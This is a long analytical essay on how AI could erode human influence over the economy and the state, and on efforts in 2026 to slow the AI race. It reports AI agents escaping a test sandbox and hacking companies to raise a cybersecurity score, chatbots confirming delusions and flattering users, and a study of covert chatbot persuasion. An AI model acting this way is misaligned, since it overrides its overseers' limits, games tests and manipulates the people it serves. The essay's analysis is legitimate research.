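The comparison with oil states understates the danger of AI in one way, because oil states still need citizens as soldiers, officials and teachers. A state that had automated those jobs would depend on its people even less. The comparison also overstates the danger, because some of the countries furthest ahead in AI are old democracies, which would start with working courts and elections. Private companies also own most of the AI, so a government would have to tax them, and they would compete with it for influence. That makes it harder for a ruler to live on AI revenue alone, but it doesn't obviously help ordinary citizens.

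The small Gulf states are perhaps the closest existing model of an automated economy, with migrants in place of the machines. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are only about a tenth of the population. They receive generous benefits, while the migrants who do most of the work can't vote and may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. The citizens keep their income through legal status rather than labour, as people might in an automated economy, and they have little say over their rulers.

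### Groups that don't work but keep their income

Pensioners in rich democracies are the best example of people keeping influence after they stop working. Nearly every year since 2011, the British government has raised the state pension by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever was highest. From 2016 to 2020 it froze most benefits for working-age people, many of whom had jobs. Pensioners did better because older people vote in large numbers, and probably also because younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

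So votes can replace labour as a source of influence, at least in a country where most other people still work. If everybody lived on state payments, there would be no working majority expecting to need them later, and machines might replace the officials and soldiers who now carry out voters' decisions. Groups without votes have depended on other people's goodwill, which children usually get from their parents. But Nazi Germany murdered disabled people partly on the grounds that they cost more than they produced.

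Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, from a fund built up with oil money. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's payment. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, because the dividend, like other spending, needs approval every year. Residents still have their vote and their dividend, but politicians decide each year how large the dividend is.

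### Labour's share of income and the use of AI

The labour share is the percentage of output that goes to workers (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, or BLS, 2026). In the United States, it fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a November speech that the fall began in 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026).

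AI can't have caused most of this fall. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so 7 to 10 of the 11 points were lost long before ChatGPT appeared. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, an economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent gains in American productivity predate AI. The labour share also leaves out what people earn from stocks and pensions, so it can fall a long way while all the income still goes to people, though to fewer of them.

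Figures on AI use are easier to interpret but are weaker evidence about influence. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. The 53% includes people who only ask a chatbot to tidy up an email every few months, which doesn't involve giving up any influence.

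### From doing the work to supervising it

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) looks more closely at what happens to the work itself. Armstrong and Shah's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. They interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school.

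Where companies introduced AI, employees tended to move from doing a task to overseeing it. Some customer service staff, for instance, now monitor customers' conversations with a bot instead of talking to customers themselves. The change in duties was not a promotion. Supervising machines can be interesting and well paid, as in a nuclear power station, or it can mean hours of tedious checking. The effect on skills also varied. Some tools let beginners do work that used to require experience, while others required as much expertise as before, or more.

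The companies often limited what AI could do. One used a language model to sort customers' questions but not to answer them, because managers couldn't predict exactly what it would write. A simpler program answered each kind of question with a fixed, approved reply. Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have a good deal of choice about how AI changes jobs, which fits Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that people will keep control by directing and checking machines.

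However, the study is weak evidence about the future because the companies were mostly large and had agreed to take part, and AI agents that act on their own appeared only near the end of the research. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that prolonged automation may erode the skills people need to supervise AI agents. People could therefore keep their jobs as supervisors without still being in control.

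### How often people hand their judgement to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?*, by four researchers, two of them from the AI company Anthropic, examines more personal handovers. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

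Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which includes Claude confirming a delusion, made up 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Rates also varied a lot by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, not only risk. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they had taken a step that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it ("it wasn't me"). These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

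Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risk higher than usual. A company that trained its chatbot to please people could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. Such conversations also seemed to become more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who left ratings might explain this.

The classification was fairly rough. The model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" counted as agreement. And a person who lets Claude write their love letters may lose something important without losing any influence over the economy or the state. The authors accept that they measured nothing as permanent or pervasive as the society-wide loss Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe.

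### Can a chatbot quietly change people's politics?

If chatbots could change voters' minds without their noticing, people might keep their votes but lose control of what they vote for. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

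| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change in the covert group was small enough that the true effect could easily be zero. One reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to make the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. People also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

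The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people in the covert group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. An earlier test in the same experiment suggests how fast such effects fade. People whom the chatbot steered towards a more positive view of social media shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

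Velez and colleagues studied one little-discussed issue and changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company that trained its model to persuade might do better, and even a small effect could decide a close election. Still, their result is reassuring about the risk of a secret campaign by a single company. It is less reassuring about the slower cultural change that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people ask AI about most things and nobody needs to hide anything. The open conversations in the experiment, which worked very well, would be more relevant to that change.

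### What would show a loss of influence

People can use AI without depending on it, and depend on it without losing influence. Suppose a hospital's managers let AI draw up the staff rota every week. They don't depend on it if they could go back to a spreadsheet tomorrow, but they do if nobody remembers how to write a rota. They have lost influence over the rota only if they tell the system to give nurses more rest between shifts, and months later the nurses still get no more rest than before. *Who's in Charge?* makes a similar distinction with navigation. Someone who forgets how to steer by the stars and relies on satellites has lost a skill but can still choose where to go.

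Surveys measure how much people use AI, and switching the systems off for a few days would measure how much people depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues want to track indicators that, according to EconoTimes, include AI's share of economic output and its part in major business decisions. These would measure how much AI does, but not whether it does what people want, since they would be just as high if AI served everyone perfectly.

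A better measure would record what happens when people want something changed, as political scientists already do in studies of public opinion. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared what different groups wanted on 1,779 policy questions with what the government did. It found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the wishes of the rich and of interest groups. Later researchers pointed out that the middle class and the rich agree on about nine in ten questions, and that the rich got their way on only slightly more than half of the rest. We can therefore learn little about who has influence from the questions on which the groups agree.

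The same method would work for decisions that AI makes or shapes. Suppose researchers follow 200 cases a year in which voters, shareholders or managers clearly want to reverse such a decision, and in 120 of those cases the decision is reversed within a year. If that number fell to 40 over a decade, while people in similar places with little AI kept succeeding as often as before, AI would be the likely cause. Researchers could measure bargaining power separately by how much output falls during a strike. If a dockers' strike once cut a port's traffic by 90% and ten years later cuts it by only 20%, the port no longer needs the dockers much. If the dockers could still get decisions reversed by voting, that would be strong evidence that rights can outlast bargaining power.

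This measure can also miss lost influence. If AI changed what people want, they would disagree with it less often and would seem to have kept their influence, so researchers would need to repeat experiments like the one on covert persuasion. People who expected to lose might also stop trying, and the few remaining attempts could then succeed quite often. Researchers could detect this only by asking the people who didn't try what they would have changed if they had thought it possible.

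## Could competitors and governments restrain the race in time?

People can try to slow the race that threatens their influence as long as they can still get decisions reversed. By late 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had said they wanted it slower, but none had dropped out.

### Why cautious rivals still race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

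Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A larger µ means skill matters more compared with cutting corners, because a team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* equally careful teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

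*s* × *e* ÷ µ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With five teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. All five would be two and a half times better off if they all took full precautions. But a team that did so alone would cut its chance of winning from 20% to about 3%.

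Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds danger because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*. If it were more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. With *e* = 1, for example, a leader who is 0.1 ahead takes only a tenth of full precautions.

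Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to just over 1% with five.

The result about knowledge doesn't justify secrecy about dangers or precautions. Unlike the teams in the model, real developers don't know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, so a company that told its rivals about a near-disaster could make them more careful. Inspectors could also check everyone's precautions without revealing anyone's capabilities, but the model has no inspectors or governments. Armstrong and colleagues note that real teams might have only vague information, or feel more hostile to some rivals than to others. The model's biggest limit here is that only the winner can cause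 a disaster, in a single event. That fits a race to build AI that could take over the world better than it fits a slow loss of human influence, to which every company that automates contributes a little.

### Two treaties between the same rivals

Even hostile rivals can restrain themselves if they can check on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did so with one kind of weapon but not with another.

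In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700. Each side's inspectors visited the other's bases. One banned Soviet missile looked just like a permitted one from the outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Both countries had also signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, and Russia admitted it only in 1992.

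The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was easier to verify than the 1972 ban on biological weapons, because missiles are large and easy to count, whereas equipment that grows germs for weapons looks much like equipment that makes vaccines. Hostility doesn't explain the difference, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed both treaties while relations were improving. The missile treaty also required fairly little, because each side kept thousands of longer-range warheads. Even so, it came four decades into the nuclear arms race and lasted only until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. New START, which limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

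Like biology, AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect whether an AI system will do harm. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre but would struggle to tell what the chips were doing. AI also comes from private companies and changes faster than diplomats negotiate.

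Inspection software can also be written to cheat. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes a 2015 contest to write a program that would cheat when checking nuclear warheads but look honest to expert readers. The winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have used it to pretend to dismantle weapons it was keeping.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

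In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web notes in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). This is unsurprising under the model, in which a team that is careful alone mostly lets another team win the race. Still, Anthropic presents itself as especially responsible, so its decision suggests that the pressure to keep up is strong.

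A scare in July added to the pressure for restraint. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said this had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

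A week later, employees of the leading companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). In the statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers warned that automated research might outrun people's ability to control AI, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask for a pause or promise to slow down themselves. Their request was far more modest than the ban on superintelligence that over 50,000 people had backed by late 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

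In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House has since given the companies until 31 December to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. A company that misses these deadlines will break no law, but outsiders will be able to see that it missed them.

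In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants Congress to go further and require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also proposes a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to control the overall pace of development. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

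Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before any model that advances the frontier can help to build a more capable one. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A delay of that size is a real sacrifice, but both measures are company policy, and Anthropic could drop them as it dropped its promise to pause.

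Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the law Amodei has in mind would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference from a 14-day wait matters more as research speeds up. If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows up to 26 rounds of development a year, while 60 to 90 days allows only four to six. When a round takes six months, the 14-day wait adds about 8% to its length. If AI cut a round to two weeks, the same wait would halve the speed of development. Companies could partly get around any such limit by making larger improvements in each round.

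Amodei also hopes that good practices will spread through a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the model, this makes caution less of a disadvantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race to superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that the company calling for a slower race was winning it.

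International promises are vaguer. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

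Governments can impose binding limits on AI companies as well as collect promises from them. In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This was probably the year's clearest case of binding restraint, though it applied to the release of finished models and not to the pace of research. Some states also have binding safety laws, but the lawmakers behind the three strongest evidently didn't think these were enough. They wrote in September that only coordinated pacing was likely to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

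Some of the promises may become law as a result of the midterm elections. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. It would still need President Trump's signature. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that people outside Anthropic have responded coldly to Amodei's proposals. Even a good American law would leave China free to continue the race, though Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a US–China hotline for reporting incidents.

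### A single authority and its dangers

Bostrom's remedy goes much further than any of these laws and promises. He thinks only a singleton, which would have no rivals to lose ground to, could stop harmful evolution for good.

Bostrom suggests that a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced could restrain competition. Such an arrangement could leave most of life alone and intervene only when something threatened its basic rules. He rejects trying to prevent ruthless competitors from ever arising. Minds change as they learn and combine in unexpected ways, so only a static society that banned experiments could be sure of success. Some people alive today would also happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them to multiply, and he sees no ethical way to remove them.

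Assadi asks whether humanity can choose its future at all. Nobody chose farming, for example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, and the larger groups won the fights over territory. Assadi thinks people could escape such pressure in three ways: through a world government, through strong cooperation between independent powers, or because defence became so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, then

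P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defence),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions are also missing. Someone who puts these at 70%, 60% and 50% should expect an unchosen future with a probability of at least 21%, provided that extinction or an AI takeover doesn't come first. Such a future could still turn out well, and Assadi leaves open how good or bad it would be.

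Trying to stop competition has its own dangers. It could lead to a worldwide tyranny, which might last much longer than past tyrannies because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition will also probably have less effect than its makers hope. Assadi thinks cooperation between countries may be more promising than world government.

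Carlsmith compares rulers who suppress every possible competitor to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He fears totalitarianism, but also the milder faults of guilds and monopolies, which get worse at their work while keeping newcomers out. He warns that people who want central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it and may get a different one. He also doubts that anyone could foresee and control enough to make it work.

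Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent, and he doesn't claim to know that harmful evolution is the default. Creating a singleton early would therefore be a poor remedy, since a mistake might be impossible to undo and the danger might not be real. The case for one would be stronger if selection were visibly destroying things people valued and weaker remedies had failed.

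### Limits on particular races

Narrower measures try to end one race without interfering with anything else. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey found a way to prevent overfishing without any outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for the spots and each moved to the next one every day. Anyone who cheated would have been taking another fisher's spot, and that fisher had every reason to object.

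AI developers can't easily watch one another. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and that when one company finds such an ability, it and its rivals all pause the related work. A company would then lose less ground by admitting a problem. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous abilities. But the scheme fails if the tests miss the danger or a company hides its results.

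Deposits could make cheating more expensive. Assadi describes an idea from climate policy, in which countries pay a large deposit when they sign a treaty and lose it if they break the treaty. Suppose cheating would gain an AI company $2 billion. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a deposit of just over $4 billion is enough to deter the company, but if they catch one in ten, the deposit has to exceed $20 billion. Aligned AI systems might eventually negotiate better bargains, if they are developed in time.

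A compulsory wait looks like the most practical of these measures. It delays every company by the same amount of time and doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is, and evaluators inside each company could check which models its researchers were using. But a wait only limits how fast companies develop AI. People could keep handing decisions to the models they already had, so slowing the loss of influence would also require limits on use, such as compulsory human review.

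Narrow limits can lapse, as New START did. That is a weakness if the danger lasts, but it also means a badly designed limit does less lasting harm than a badly designed singleton.

### When restraint would come too late

AI can change a lot in the time it takes to pass and enforce a law. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, AI went from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

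If human influence fades gradually, restraint comes too late once the people who want it can no longer make a government act. Elections and courts might still be running normally by then. Suppose a law takes five years to pass and enforce, and in eight years citizens will lose the power to get it enforced. They would have to start within three years, even though most of them may be getting richer during that time. The kind of public anger that Jedlička expects could make them start sooner, but only if it came while governments still had to respond to it.

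The deadline for preventing an unrecoverable collapse passes when repairs after a large failure would take longer than supplies last, which can happen years before anything collapses. After that, slowing the development of new AI does little good, because the danger comes from systems already in use, and switching them all off would cause much the same collapse. Before switching them off, people would have to rebuild backups and retrain staff, and hope that no large shock came in the meantime. OpenAI's scare in July led to a pause because everyone survived it, but if the first serious warning came after the deadline, it would be the collapse itself.

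Ruinous competition may leave the most time to act, since a small advantage can take centuries to add up. Bostrom warns that this could happen much faster if minds can copy themselves within days. A truce fails once someone outside it can win by ignoring it, and colonists travelling to other stars might soon be out of reach of any agreement. Assadi describes a deadline that would be harder to notice, which passes if competition changes what the competitors want before they gain the power to choose their future. People who gained that power later might choose a future that their ancestors would have hated.
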